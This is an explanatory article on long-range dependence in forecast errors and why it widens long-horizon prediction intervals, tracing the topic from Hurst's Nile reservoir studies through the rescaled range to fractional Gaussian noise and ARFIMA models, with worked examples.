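# Long-range dependence in forecast errors and the width of long-horizon prediction intervals

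## Forecast errors, prediction intervals and serial dependence

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future value with a stated probability, such as 90%. At long horizons, its proper width depends on how forecast errors add up. Their sum grows faster when they tend to stay on the same side of the forecast, because fewer of them cancel. The standard calculation treats the errors as independent, but in many real series even distant observations are correlated, a property called long-range dependence or "long memory". Robinson (2013), in the encyclopedia article *Long-Range Dependence*, reports that researchers have found such persistent correlation in geophysics, agriculture, chemistry, economics and finance. Each correlation may be too weak to matter for next year's forecast, but over a long horizon their combined effect can make the standard interval much too narrow.

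This matters when people plan decades ahead. The US Social Security Administration projects several economic variables as far as 75 years ahead, and work on climate policy uses forecasts of output per person to 2100, as Lunsford and West (2024) note in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*.

### Errors, intervals and coverage

A forecast error is the value that occurred minus the forecast of it. Each error has a forecast date and an outcome date, and the forecast horizon, h, is the number of time steps between them. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, observes that errors grow with the horizon for nearly all methods, because the errors of the single steps build up. Chatfield also distinguishes a confidence interval, which is for a fixed but unknown quantity such as the true mean of a series, from a prediction interval, which is for a future value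 that would vary even if the forecaster knew the mean exactly.

Most prediction intervals used in practice are the forecast plus or minus a multiplier times the standard deviation of the error at that horizon. If the errors are normally distributed, the multiplier is 1.96 for a 95% interval, 1.64 for 90% and 1.28 for 80%. In the *STAT 520* course slides, Hitchcock forecasts an average temperature of 68.3 degrees for Dubuque in June 1976. The standard deviation of the noise is 3.7 degrees, so the 95% interval runs from 61.05 to 75.55.

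The cone on a hurricane map is an everyday example. The National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* explains that forecasters draw circles along a storm's predicted track, each sized to contain two-thirds of the official errors of the previous five years. For the Atlantic in 2026, the radius is 25 nautical miles at 12 hours ahead and 200 at 120 hours. The two-thirds is the cone's nominal coverage, and it is a choice. The center's new experimental cone is to take in 90% of the possibilities, according to Ocean News' *National Hurricane Center to Issue New Forecast Cone Graphics*. By design, one position in three should fall outside the usual circles, so the cone's edge does not mark the limit of where the storm can go.

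Realized coverage is the share of actual outcomes that fell inside the intervals. If 60 of the next 100 storm positions land inside their circles, realized coverage is 60% against a nominal 67%. Calibration is agreement between the nominal coverage and the true frequency of hits. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004) word it this way in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*: events with a declared probability p occur with relative frequency p. Realized coverage only estimates that true frequency, and the estimate is poor when there are few forecasts. For example, perfectly calibrated 90% intervals will contain 16 or fewer of 20 independent outcomes about 13% of the time.

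A well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, imagine a meteorologist who sees the current state of the atmosphere, and a colleague who ignores it and issues the same long-run distribution every day. Both have correct coverage. In their setup the colleague's error variance is twice as large, so the colleague's intervals are about 1.4 times as wide. They call the narrowness of the forecasts "sharpness", and recommend making forecasts as sharp as calibration allows. The same standard applies to long-horizon intervals, where a forecaster can always achieve coverage by making the interval very wide.

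Prediction intervals are more commonly too narrow. In R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow*, a post by the statistician Rob Hyndman, nominal 95% intervals from a family of exponential smoothing models (which forecast from weighted averages of past values) covered only between 71% and 87% of outcomes. Such intervals allow for random error but not for mistakes in the estimated parameters or in the choice of model. Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited*, add that a model's errors tend to be smaller on the data used to fit it than on new data, so an interval based on the fit tends to be too narrow. Dependence between errors is a separate problem, because even a forecaster who knows exactly how large one year's error tends to be may badly misjudge the error of a fifty-year total.

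### The square-root rule

Suppose a forecaster wants the total of the next h values of a series. Write the error at each step as e(1), e(2) and so on up to e(h), and let each have mean zero and standard deviation s. The error of the total is their sum, S(h). If the errors are independent, their variances simply add:

Var S(h) = s² + s² + … + s² = h s²

The standard deviation of the total is the square root of this, s√h. With normal errors, the 95% interval is the forecast total plus or minus 1.96s√h. The margin grows from 1.96s at h = 1 to 19.6s at h = 100. It grows only tenfold when the horizon grows a hundredfold because positive and negative errors offset each other.

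The same rule applies to the level of a series that moves by independent steps, since the level h steps ahead is today's level plus h changes. *Prediction intervals*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, gives an example using the Dow Jones stock index. The last value, 3830, is also the forecast for every later day, and the one-day errors have a standard deviation of 22. The 95% interval for the next day is 3787 to 3873. Ten days ahead, the margin is 1.96 × 22 × √10, or about 136 points, so the interval is 3694 to 3966. According to the textbook, the calculation holds if the errors are uncorrelated.

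Hurricane forecast errors grow faster than the square-root rule implies. Under that rule, a horizon ten times longer should multiply the radius by √10, about 3.2, but the Atlantic circles grow by a factor of eight. The steps are therefore not both independent and equal in size, but showing that long memory is the cause would take separate evidence. Fast growth can also occur because a small early error in a storm's position puts it among different winds, so that later errors grow out of earlier ones.

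### What correlation does to a total

The autocorrelation ρ(k) of a series is the correlation between values k steps apart, where k is called the lag. Autocorrelation is simplest for a stationary series, one whose mean, variance and autocorrelations stay the same over time. The simplest case for prediction intervals is a forecaster who knows the mean of such a series and forecasts it at every horizon. The errors are then the deviations of the series from its mean, so they have the same autocorrelations as the series.

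When errors are correlated, the variance of their sum contains a covariance for every pair of steps as well as the separate variances. Among h steps there are h − 1 pairs at lag 1, h − 2 pairs at lag 2, and in general h − k pairs at lag k. Each pair contributes twice its covariance, s²ρ(k). Collecting the terms gives the formula in Samorodnitsky (2006), in *Long memory and self-similar processes*:

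Var S(h) = s² [ h + 2 Σ (h − k) ρ(k) ], with the sum over k = 1, …, h − 1

With two steps and ρ(1) = 0.5, the variance is 3s², compared with 2s² under independence, and the interval is 22% wider. Negative autocorrelations would narrow the interval, because a low value would tend to follow a high one. If every correlation were 1, the variance would be h²s² and the width would grow in proportion to h. So for positively correlated errors, an interval for a hundred-step total must be between 10 and 100 times as wide as the interval for one step, and a forecaster cannot narrow that range from s alone.

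Weak correlations matter because there are so many pairs of errors. Over 100 steps, there are 100 variances but 4,950 pairs. A uniform correlation of only 0.05 would add 495s² to the variance of 100s² under independence, making the interval more than twice as wide as the square-root rule implies.

### Short-range and long-range dependence

Correlations usually shrink as the lag grows, and how fast they shrink determines what happens at long horizons. In an autoregression of order one, or AR(1), each deviation from the mean is a fixed fraction φ of the previous deviation plus a new random shock. Its autocorrelation at lag k is φᵏ, so it decays geometrically. With φ = 0.5, it halves at every step. Under power-law decay, ρ(k) is proportional to k raised to a negative power, so it shrinks by a fixed proportion each time the lag doubles. The table compares two series that have the same autocorrelation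 at lag 1.

| Lag k | Geometric: 0.5ᵏ | Sum up to lag k | Power law: 0.5 × k^(−0.4) | Sum up to lag k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 12.7 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 52 |

An autocorrelation of 0.08 at lag 100 would be hard to tell from zero in most records. But the sum of the power-law autocorrelations grows without limit as lags are added, while the geometric sum converges to 1.

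A series has short-range dependence if the absolute values of its autocorrelations have a finite sum. It has long-range dependence if its autocorrelations are positive and decay like a power of the lag, so slowly that their sum is infinite. *A brief history of long memory* (Graves, Gramacy and colleagues, 2014) describes the infinite sum as the usual convention in statistics. It also connects power-law decay with the absence of a characteristic timescale, meaning that there is no span of years after which the past stops mattering for practical purposes. Samorodnitsky points out that the field has never fully agreed on what long memory is, partly because correlations do not exist for series with infinite variance. The infinite sum is still a sensible criterion for interval width, because the variance of a total depends on the sum of the autocorrelations.

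If the autocorrelations of the errors have a finite sum, the variance of the total error over h periods eventually grows in proportion to h. Short-range dependence then widens the interval by a constant factor, and the width still grows with the square root of h. For an AR(1), the factor approaches the square root of (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) as h increases. With φ = 0.5 this limit is 1.73, and at h = 100 the interval is already 1.72 times as wide as under independence. With φ = 0.9 the limit is about 4.4, which is large but still a fixed correction that a forecaster can make once. If the sum is infinite, the factor keeps rising with the horizon, so no fixed correction works for all horizons.

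The definition concerns the limit, but forecasters work at finite horizons. An AR(1) with φ = 0.99 has short-range dependence, yet its autocorrelations take about 69 steps to halve. The interval for its ten-step total is 9.8 times as wide as the one-step interval, close to the factor of ten that perfect correlation would give. Knowing that dependence is short-range is therefore little help in judging an interval's width unless one also compares the memory of the series with the horizon.

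The usual measure of the strength of long-range dependence is the Hurst exponent, H. The standard deviation of a running total of n values grows like n^H. The exponent is named after Harold Edwin Hurst, who studied the records of the Nile. Hassler notes in *Time series analysis with long memory in view* that only three values in those records from 737 to 805 lie above the average. Independence and short-range dependence ordinarily give H = 0.5, which is the square-root rule. Long-range dependence gives an H between 0.5 and 1, and Robinson shows that the autocorrelations at lag k then decay like k^(2H − 2). The power-law series in the table has an exponent of −0.4, so H = 0.8. Economists more often use the memory parameter d from ARFIMA models, which extend ordinary autoregressive models to long memory. For a stationary series d = H − 0.5, so the series in the table has d = 0.3.

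### Three kinds of target

"A forecast for 25 years ahead" can mean a single future value, an average or total over the whole horizon, or the level that a trending series will have reached. These need different intervals, and dependence affects them differently. If an economy's annual growth varies independently around a known mean, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the 95% interval for growth in the twenty-fifth year alone is the mean plus or minus 3.9 points. For average growth over the 25 years, the margin is only 0.8 points, because good and bad years offset each other. For the level of output at the end, the 25 errors accumulate and the margin is 19.6 points on a logarithmic scale, which is a range from about 18% below the forecast to 22% above it.

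Positive autocorrelation does not widen the prediction interval for a single year, because the variance of one value includes no covariances. It may narrow the interval, because the latest observation helps predict later ones. In an AR(1) with φ = 0.5, using the latest value makes the one-step interval 13% narrower than an interval based on the mean alone. The gain falls to 3% at two steps and soon vanishes. As the horizon grows, the interval for a single value of a stationary series therefore levels off at a width set by the ordinary spread of the series.

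The variance of a total or an average includes all the covariances between the errors in it. An average is a total divided by h, so the covariances widen both intervals by the same percentage, although the interval for a total grows with the horizon and the interval for an average shrinks. Lunsford and West forecast the average over the next 10, 25 or 50 years, and intervals for the separate years cannot replace an interval for that average. Chatfield, who deals only with single values, gives a related warning. If a forecaster computes a 95% interval for each month of the coming year, the chance that at least one month falls outside its interval is much greater than 5%. With independent errors it would be 46%.

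On a logarithmic scale, the future level of a trending series, such as output or consumer prices, is today's level plus all the growth in between, so the error in forecasting the level is the sum of the errors in forecasting growth. Lunsford and West therefore forecast growth rates for such series rather than levels. They also note that treating growth as independent from year to year is the same as treating the logarithm of output as a random walk with drift, which moves by a constant plus an independent shock. If growth rates instead have long-range dependence, each year's growth may look nearly as unpredictable as it would under independence, but below-average growth in one decade tends to continue into the next, and the level does not return to a mean.

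## Hurst's Nile studies and the models they led to

Hurst came to long-range dependence by studying how large a reservoir must be to release the same amount of water every year. Such a reservoir gains the surplus of wet years and loses the shortfall of dry ones, so its contents are a running total of departures from the average flow. If wet years tend to follow wet years and dry years follow dry, this total varies over a wider range and the reservoir has to be larger. The same arithmetic applies to a prediction interval for a total over many periods, with forecast errors in place of the departures.

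### The reservoir problem

Hurst, a physicist from Oxford, worked for the Egyptian government from 1906 to 1968, according to Sutcliffe's obituary (1979), *Harold Edwin Hurst*. The department he headed measured rainfall and river flow throughout the Nile basin. In the 1940s he and two colleagues proposed "century storage", their term for reservoirs in Lake Victoria and Lake Albert large enough to carry water over from one run of years to another. Egypt later built the Aswan High Dam instead, but on the same principle of long-term storage.

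Engineers decide how large such a reservoir must be by imagining an ideal dam. In the description by Graves and colleagues, the outflow is uniform, the reservoir ends the period as full as it began, it never overflows, and its capacity is the smallest that meets these conditions. In his 1951 paper *Long-Term Storage Capacity of Reservoirs*, Hurst kept a running total of each year's departure from the mean flow and used the difference between the highest and lowest totals as the required storage.

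Engineers had sized reservoirs in much this way since the 1880s, using whatever record of flows they had. The hydrologist Vit Klemes, in *Scaling versus Hurst*, recalls that they assumed the required storage had a correct value, which a longer record would approach as a sample mean approaches the true mean. Hurst showed that there is no such value, because the required storage keeps growing as the record lengthens. Klemes considers this Hurst's most important contribution to reservoir design. The growth in storage is expected of a running total, whose spread grows with the horizon even when the errors are independent, so the remaining question was how fast the storage grows.

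### The rescaled range

For a record of N values x(1), …, x(N) with mean m, let Y(k) be the running total of the first k departures:

Y(k) = [x(1) − m] + [x(2) − m] + … + [x(k) − m]

The adjusted range R is the largest Y(k) minus the smallest. It is called "adjusted" because it uses the record's own mean, which makes the running total end at zero. S is the record's standard deviation, the square root of the average squared departure from the mean. The rescaled range is R/S.

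Suppose a river delivers 5, 7, 6, 2, 1 and 3 units of water in six successive years. The mean is 4. The table shows the running total for these flows and for the same six flows in a different order.

| Year | Flow | Departure | Running total | Flow, reordered | Departure | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +1 | 1 | 5 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | +3 | 4 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 | +2 | 6 | 7 | +3 | 2 |
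| 4 | 2 | −2 | 4 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 6 | +2 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 0 |

In the original order, the running total goes from 0 to 6, so R = 6. A reservoir that starts empty and releases 4 units a year would hold 6 units after the third year and nothing after the sixth. The squared departures add up to 28, so S is the square root of 28/6, or 2.16, and R/S is 2.78. In the second order, the wet and dry years alternate and the running total stays between −1 and 2, so R = 3 and a reservoir half the size would be enough. The mean and S are unchanged, so R/S falls to 1.39.

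Graves and colleagues call Hurst's reasons for dividing by S unclear. Klemes (1979), in *Storage reservoir reliability and the Hurst phenomenon*, says Hurst wanted to compare samples without the difference in range that comes from some flows being more variable than others. The division also makes R/S unitless, so researchers can compare river flows with a tree-ring series.

### The square-root law for independent flows

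If the flows are independent, R/S grows with the square root of N, for the same reason that the interval for a total does. The constant takes one more step. The running total starts at zero and returns to zero. Divide it by S√N and, for a long record, it behaves like a Brownian bridge, the continuous random path that one gets from independent normal steps on condition that the path ends where it began. The probability that a Brownian bridge rises above a level x at some point is e^(−2x²). Adding up this probability over all positive x gives the average height of the peak, √(π/8), or 0.627. By symmetry the average depth of the lowest point is the same, so the average range is twice this, 1.253, which is √(π/2). Hence, for large N:

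average R/S ≈ √(πN/2) = √(1.57N) = 1.25√N

Hurst reached this result in 1951 by an informal argument from coin tossing. Sutcliffe reports that Hurst checked it by shaking sixpences in a box and throwing them on a table. In the same year, the probabilist William Feller used the theory of Brownian motion to prove the result for R when the standard deviation is known, without assuming that the flows are normal. Graves and colleagues credit Mandelbrot and Murad Taqqu with the later proof for R/S.

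The square-root law is a limit for long records, and the average R of short records falls below it. Graves and colleagues give the exact formula for the average R of independent normal values, which Solari and Anis derived in 1957. With a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives 1.89 at N = 6, compared with 3.07 from the square-root law. At N = 100, the values are 11.4 and 12.5.

With short-range dependence, the average R/S still grows as √N, but with a different constant. It approaches 1.25√N times the square root of the sum of the autocorrelations over all lags, positive, negative and zero. For an AR(1) with φ = 0.5, this extra factor is √3, or 1.73, the same factor that applies to the width of the prediction interval for a long total.

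### What Hurst found

Hurst's 1951 paper covered 690 series of 75 geophysical phenomena, including river levels, rainfall, temperature, air pressure, tree rings, the thickness of mud layers and sunspots. The records ran from about 30 to 2,000 years. In a passage that Klemes quotes, Hurst explained that long series of river discharges were scarce, so he extended the work to rainfall and, when rainfall behaved like the rivers, to other long natural series as stand-ins for river flow. Because there were about nine series for each phenomenon, the series provide far fewer than 690 independent confirmations.

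To each series Hurst fitted the formula

R/S = (N/2)^K, so that K = log(R/S) / log(N/2)

The formula gives R/S = 1 at N = 2, which is correct for any two unequal numbers. The estimates of K averaged 0.72 or 0.73 and ranged from 0.46 to 0.96. Sutcliffe gives their standard deviation as 0.09. Graves and colleagues give 0.006, which cannot be the standard deviation of the individual estimates given that range.

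The following table compares the square-root law with Hurst's formula at the average K of 0.72.

| Length of record N | Independent flows, √(1.57N) | Hurst's average, (N/2)^0.72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 16.7 | 1.3 |
| 500 | 28.0 | 53.3 | 1.9 |
| 2,000 | 56.0 | 144.5 | 2.6 |

Over a century, the natural series required about a third more storage than independent ones, and over two thousand years, more than two and a half times as much. Hydrologists call this excess growth the Hurst phenomenon. *Harold Edwin Hurst* (Sutcliffe, Hurst and colleagues, 2015) describes it in terms of the original problem, in which maintaining a given yield from the Nile required a larger reservoir than random series implied.

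Independent records of 100 years would average a K of about 0.62, because Hurst's formula fixes the constant as well as the exponent. The common comparison of the observed average of 0.72 with a theoretical 0.5 therefore exaggerates the discrepancy, though the excess is real in the long records.

Five years later, the American hydrologist Walter Langbein published a discussion of Hurst's work that gave forecasters better evidence. He examined how much the averages of shorter stretches varied within Hurst's data. If yearly values were independent, the standard deviation of an n-year average would fall like n^(−0.5). Langbein found that it fell more slowly, roughly like n^(−0.28), which corresponds to H = 0.72 for totals. This is close to Hurst's figure, but Langbein obtained it without using ranges. He measured the spread of averages directly, and the width of a long-horizon interval depends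 on the spread of averages and totals.

Hurst described "long stretches when the floods are generally high" and similar runs of low floods, in a passage that Graves and colleagues quote. He wrote that there was no regularity in when these runs began or how many years they lasted.

### Does it matter for a real reservoir?

According to Klemes, the clustering of dry years matters less than the ranges suggest. Klemes built an example with two 36-year series of river flow, in which every year's flow was either 1 or 3 units. Both series had a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation between neighbouring years, but the dry years were more clustered in one of them. Perfect regulation required a capacity of 6 units for the ordinary series and 9 for the clustered one, which is 50% more.

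Klemes then asked what would happen if the engineers had ignored the clustering and built for 6 units. The reservoir would still have delivered its full target 91.8% of the time, but it is very large, holding three years of average flow. With a capacity of one year's flow, the reservoir met the target 86.2% of the time for the ordinary series and 80.6% for the clustered one. At half a year's flow, the difference disappeared. A finite reservoir spills when it is full and runs out when it is empty, and each time part of the accumulated surplus or deficit is not carried forward.

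In 1972, however, the hydrologists James Wallis and Nicholas Matalas showed that long-memory flows generally require larger reservoirs than AR(1) flows do. Klemes and two colleagues replied in 1981 that the extra few percent of storage is usually smaller than the uncertainty in the reliability estimate. This seems a fair objection for a dam of ordinary size. It does not carry over to forecasting, because a sum of forecast errors, unlike the water in a reservoir, has no upper or lower limit. If growth falls short of the forecast for thirty years, nothing resets the accumulated error in the level of output, and the interval has to cover all of it.

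The example also shows that the pattern Hurst found can arise by chance in 36 years of data, because Klemes drew the clustered series from an independent random process.

### The Nile records

Writers on long memory often illustrate Hurst's discovery with a series that is probably not the one he relied on most. He based his plans for century storage on annual flows, the natural measure for sizing reservoirs. For a longer record, he used the Roda gauge in Cairo. Klemes (1976), in *Geophysical Time Series and Catastrophism*, dates Hurst's studies from about 1936 and describes their Roda series as the maximum flood stages, in a record that goes back to 641. Jarvis (1936), an American engineer, published thirteen centuries of Roda stages in *Flood-Stage Records of the River Nile*.

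The standard example today is the series of 663 annual minimum levels at the same gauge from 622 to 1284. They come from a history of the Nile that Omar Toussoun published in Cairo in 1925. Mandelbrot and Wallis, who repeated Hurst's analysis in the 1960s on many of the same kinds of data, list Toussoun among their sources in *Some Long-Run Properties of Geophysical Records* (reprinted in 1995). The minima then entered statistics textbooks through Jan Beran's in 1994 and Donald Percival and Andrew Walden's in 2000. According to the documentation of *NileMin*, a public copy of the data, these years were chosen because people consider them more homogeneous and reliable than the full record. The gauge record has few gaps before about 1470 and larger ones afterwards.

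Even this widely used series has circulated in several lengths. According to *Nile River Minima*, the R Documentation page for a copy of the data in the statistical software R, the file Beran supplied stopped after 500 values, in 1121, although the book reported 660. Someone added the missing values by hand and arrived at 653. The current file has all 663. Published estimates of H for "the Nile data" may therefore cover different numbers of years, and it helps to check this before comparing them.

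Results from the minima may not apply to the floods. *Fourier analysis of Nile flood levels* (Hameed, 1984) compared the two for the years 622 to 1470 and found more regular cycles in the minima, including one of about 18.4 years. The low level depends on a different season from the flood, and therefore on different parts of a very large basin.

### Why ordinary models failed

For more than a decade, no stationary model accounted for the exponent. Feller suggested that dependence between successive years might be the cause. But the usual models of dependence all had autocorrelations with a finite sum, and under these models R/S follows the square-root law once the record is long enough. The statistician P. A. P. Moran wrote in 1959 that only dependence "of a very peculiar kind" could prevent this. He thought it more likely that Hurst's records were too short for the limit to apply. Others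 proposed a mean that drifts or jumps, and Hurst got an exponent of about 0.72 when he simulated a shifting mean with a pack of cards.

Mandelbrot came to the problem from finance, where he had been studying price changes, which are extreme far more often than a normal distribution predicts. According to Graves and colleagues, he first assumed that similar extremes explained Hurst's result. However, most of Hurst's data were close to normal, and in simulations R/S followed the square-root law for independent values whatever their distribution. The remaining explanation was dependence between values, and Mandelbrot was willing to accept autocorrelations with an infinite sum.

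### Fractional Brownian motion and fractional Gaussian noise

Ordinary Brownian motion is the continuous version of a random walk with independent normal steps. In 1968 Mandelbrot and the mathematician John Van Ness generalised it to fractional Brownian motion, written B(t). The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had studied the same process in 1940, but Mandelbrot and Van Ness were the first to put it to practical use.

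The path starts at zero, it is normally distributed with mean zero, and the distribution of its change over an interval depends only on the interval's length. What sets it apart is self-similarity. If one stretches time by any factor c, the path has the same statistical properties as the original path multiplied by c^H, where H lies between 0 and 1. A century of the process looks like a decade of it on a different scale. With s as the standard deviation of the change over one time step, it follows that

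Var B(t) = s² t^(2H)

H = 0.5 gives ordinary Brownian motion, whose variance is proportional to time.

The covariance between the path's positions at times t and u follows from this. The change between the two times has variance s²|t − u|^(2H). It also equals, by the usual rule for a difference, Var B(t) + Var B(u) − 2 Cov[B(t), B(u)]. Solving for the covariance gives

Cov[B(t), B(u)] = (s²/2) [ t^(2H) + u^(2H) − |t − u|^(2H) ]

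One can also build the path from independent shocks. A shock at time u, after the start, contributes to the position at time t with a weight proportional to (t − u)^(H − 0.5). When H = 0.5, the weight is constant, so each shock shifts the path once and permanently. When H is above 0.5, the weight keeps rising, so each past shock continues to move the path in the same direction, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Shocks from before the start also contribute, each weighted by how much its weight has risen since the start.

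Fractional Gaussian noise is the series of changes in this path over successive time steps: x(i) = B(i) − B(i − 1). This series, unlike the path, is stationary, and it is the one to compare with annual flows or annual forecast errors. A total of h steps is simply the path's position after h steps, so its variance is s²h^(2H) at every h, not just in the limit. This fixes all the autocovariances. In the general formula for Var S(h), raising h by one brings in one new lag, and the second difference isolates it:

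Var S(k + 1) − 2 Var S(k) + Var S(k − 1) = 2γ(k)

Here γ(k) is the autocovariance at lag k. Putting in s²h^(2H) for the variances gives

γ(k) = (s²/2) [ |k + 1|^(2H) − 2|k|^(2H) + |k − 1|^(2H) ]

At lag 0 this equals s². At lag 1 it equals s²(2^(2H) − 2)/2, so the correlation between neighbouring values is

ρ(1) = 2^(2H − 1) − 1

The lag-1 autocorrelation of fractional Gaussian noise is 0 for H = 0.5, 0.36 for Hurst's average of 0.72, 0.52 for H = 0.8 and 0.74 for H = 0.9. It is negative when H is below 0.5, so high values tend to be followed by low ones. For large lags, ρ(k) is close to H(2H − 1)k^(2H − 2), a power law whose sum over all lags is infinite when H is above 0.5.

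Because fractional Gaussian noise scales exactly, its totals over blocks of ten or a hundred years have the same autocorrelations as its yearly values. When H = 0.79, neighbouring years correlate at 0.5, and so do neighbouring decades and neighbouring centuries. In an AR(1) with the same yearly correlation, neighbouring decades correlate at only 0.08 and neighbouring centuries at less than 0.01. A forecaster with fifty years of data could find it hard to choose between these models, but a bad century makes another one noticeably more likely only under fractional Gaussian noise.

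Mandelbrot and Van Ness showed that R/S for fractional Gaussian noise grows like N^H, which made this the first stationary normal model to reproduce Hurst's finding. Many hydrologists disliked it, partly on physical grounds. Klemes pointed out that the model makes each new value a weighted sum of all past shocks. It is hard to imagine how the temperature in May 1850 could directly affect this month's. Klemes did accept the model as a working description of the data, which is all that a prediction interval requires, but without a mechanism there is less reason to trust it beyond the length of the record.

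The other, more practical complaint was that the single parameter H has to account for both the correlation between neighbouring years and the slow swings over centuries. A river with H = 0.72 need not have the lag-one correlation of 0.36 that the model implies. Meanwhile, the methods that George Box and Gwilym Jenkins published in 1970 had made it easy to fit short-memory ARMA models, which combine autoregression with moving averages of recent shocks. In 1978 Ian McLeod and Keith Hipel compared these models with fractional Gaussian noise on six long geophysical records, and in every case an ARMA model did better on the criteria they used. For a while, hydrologists had to choose between a model that was flexible at short lags and one that reproduced the correlations at long lags.

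### ARFIMA models

The econometricians Clive Granger and Roselyne Joyeux published a solution in 1980, and the hydrologist Jonathan Hosking published it independently in 1981. Box and Jenkins had dealt with wandering series by differencing them, which means replacing each value with its change from the previous one. Let B now stand for the backshift operator, which turns x(t) into x(t − 1). Differencing once is multiplication by (1 − B), and differencing d times is multiplication by (1 − B)^d. Granger and Joyeux noticed that some series need some differencing but less than one full round, so they, like Hosking, allowed d to be a fraction.

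The binomial series, which holds for fractional powers too, says what this means:

(1 − B)^d = 1 − dB − [d(1 − d)/2] B² − [d(1 − d)(2 − d)/6] B³ − …

Writing π(k) for the coefficient of B^k, one can compute them in turn from π(0) = 1 and

π(k) = π(k − 1) × (k − 1 − d)/k

The series stops after the second term when d = 1, giving the ordinary difference, but it has infinitely many terms when d is fractional, so every past value has some weight.

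The simplest model, ARFIMA(0, d, 0), states that fractional differencing leaves only independent shocks: (1 − B)^d x(t) = e(t), where x(t) is the deviation from the mean. For d = 0.3 this is

x(t) = 0.3 x(t − 1) + 0.105 x(t − 2) + 0.060 x(t − 3) + 0.040 x(t − 4) + … + e(t)

The weights on past values add up to 1, but slowly. The first ten lags account for 62% of the total and the first hundred for 81%, so with annual data almost a fifth of the weight falls on values more than a century old.

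Solving for x(t) in terms of the shocks means dividing by (1 − B)^d:

x(t) = e(t) + d e(t − 1) + [d(1 + d)/2] e(t − 2) + [d(1 + d)(2 + d)/6] e(t − 3) + …

The weight ψ(k) on the shock k steps back starts at ψ(0) = 1 and follows ψ(k) = ψ(k − 1) × (k − 1 + d)/k. For large k, the weights shrink roughly in proportion to k^(d − 1).

In ARFIMA(0, d, 0), the variance of x(t) is the variance of a shock times the sum of the squared weights on the shocks. The squared weight on the shock k steps back shrinks like k^(2d − 2), so the sum is finite only if d is below 0.5. At d = 0.5 and above, the variance is infinite and the series is not stationary. When d is between 0 and 0.5, the series is stationary with long memory, because its autocorrelations start at ρ(1) = d/(1 − d) and shrink like k^(2d − 1) at lag k, which is too slow for their sum to be finite. At d = 0 it is a series of independent shocks.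 Between −0.5 and 0 it is stationary, with negative autocorrelations.

The next table gives the weights and autocorrelations for d = 0.3, beside the autocorrelations of fractional Gaussian noise with the matching exponent, H = 0.8.

| Lag | Weight on past value | Weight on past shock | Autocorrelation, ARFIMA | Autocorrelation, fractional Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
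| 2 | 0.105 | 0.195 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.150 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.0006 | 0.013 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

On its own, this model has the same defect as fractional Gaussian noise, since d settles the correlation at lag 1 as well as at lag 100. The full ARFIMA(p, d, q) model removes it by letting the fractionally differenced series follow an ARMA model instead of being independent:

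φ(B) (1 − B)^d x(t) = θ(B) e(t)

Here φ(B) is a polynomial with p coefficients for recent values, and θ(B) is a polynomial with q coefficients for recent shocks. If the ARMA part is stationary, these coefficients shape the autocorrelations at short lags, and d determines how fast the autocorrelations decay at long lags. Graves and colleagues think ARFIMA became the usual long-memory model in statistics and econometrics because of this flexibility, while physicists still tend to know fractional Gaussian noise better.

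Granger also suggested a possible mechanism for long memory. Suppose an economic total is the sum of many AR(1) series with different coefficients φ. If enough of the coefficients are close to 1, the total has long memory even though no component does. The effect of a shock fades quickly in most components, but takes decades to fade in a few and centuries in a very few, and the mixture of these geometric decays looks like a power law. The total does not need to store its own history, which Klemes thought such a model required.

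Mandelbrot never liked ARFIMA. He objected that it gives special status to one time interval, the one at which the data happen to be recorded, and so loses exact self-similarity. The variance of its totals over h steps grows like h^(2d + 1) only in the limit of large h. This makes little difference to prediction intervals. If the series in the table have the same standard deviation, the ARFIMA interval for a long total is about 5% narrower than the one from fractional Gaussian noise. By comparison, an error of 0.1 in H or d changes the width of a hundred-step interval by a factor of nearly 1.6.

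## How long-range dependence enters forecast errors

A series with long memory can produce forecast errors without long memory. If a series follows an ARFIMA(0, d, 0) model and the forecaster knows it, the one-step forecast errors are the model's independent shocks. The prediction interval for a total over many periods must still be wider than the square-root rule implies. Both statements hold because "dependent forecast errors" can mean two different things.

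### Errors at successive dates and surprises along the way

Suppose that at the end of every year an economist forecasts the level of output ten years ahead. The errors of the forecasts made in 1990, 1991, 1992 and so on form one series, with a fixed horizon and successive forecast dates. A second series consists of the one-step errors in the ten years after 1990, each being the difference between that year's output and the best forecast of it made one year earlier. These one-step errors accumulate into the error of the 1990 forecast.

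With a correct model, the surprises are uncorrelated at every lag. If a year of unexpectedly high growth tended to precede another, the economist could make smaller errors on average by raising the next forecast after each such year. A forecast that already makes the best use of the past cannot be improved this way.

The ten-year errors are correlated even so, because they overlap. With e(t) for the surprises and ψ(k) for the weight of a shock k steps after it occurs, the error of a forecast from date t for h steps ahead is

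e(t + h) + ψ(1) e(t + h − 1) + … + ψ(h − 1) e(t + 1)

The error of a forecast made k steps later shares h − k of these shocks with it, and none once k reaches h. The errors are therefore correlated only up to lag h − 1. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy under Long Memory* (Kruse, Leschinski and Will, 2016) starts from this standard result. For a random walk, every weight is 1, so the correlation at lag k is 1 − k/h. For ten-year forecasts, the correlation is 0.9 between errors from forecasts made one year apart and 0.5 between those made five years apart. The recession of 2009, for example, enters the error of every ten-year forecast made from the end of 1999 to the end of 2008, so ten annual forecasts in a row can be too high even if nothing is wrong with the model.

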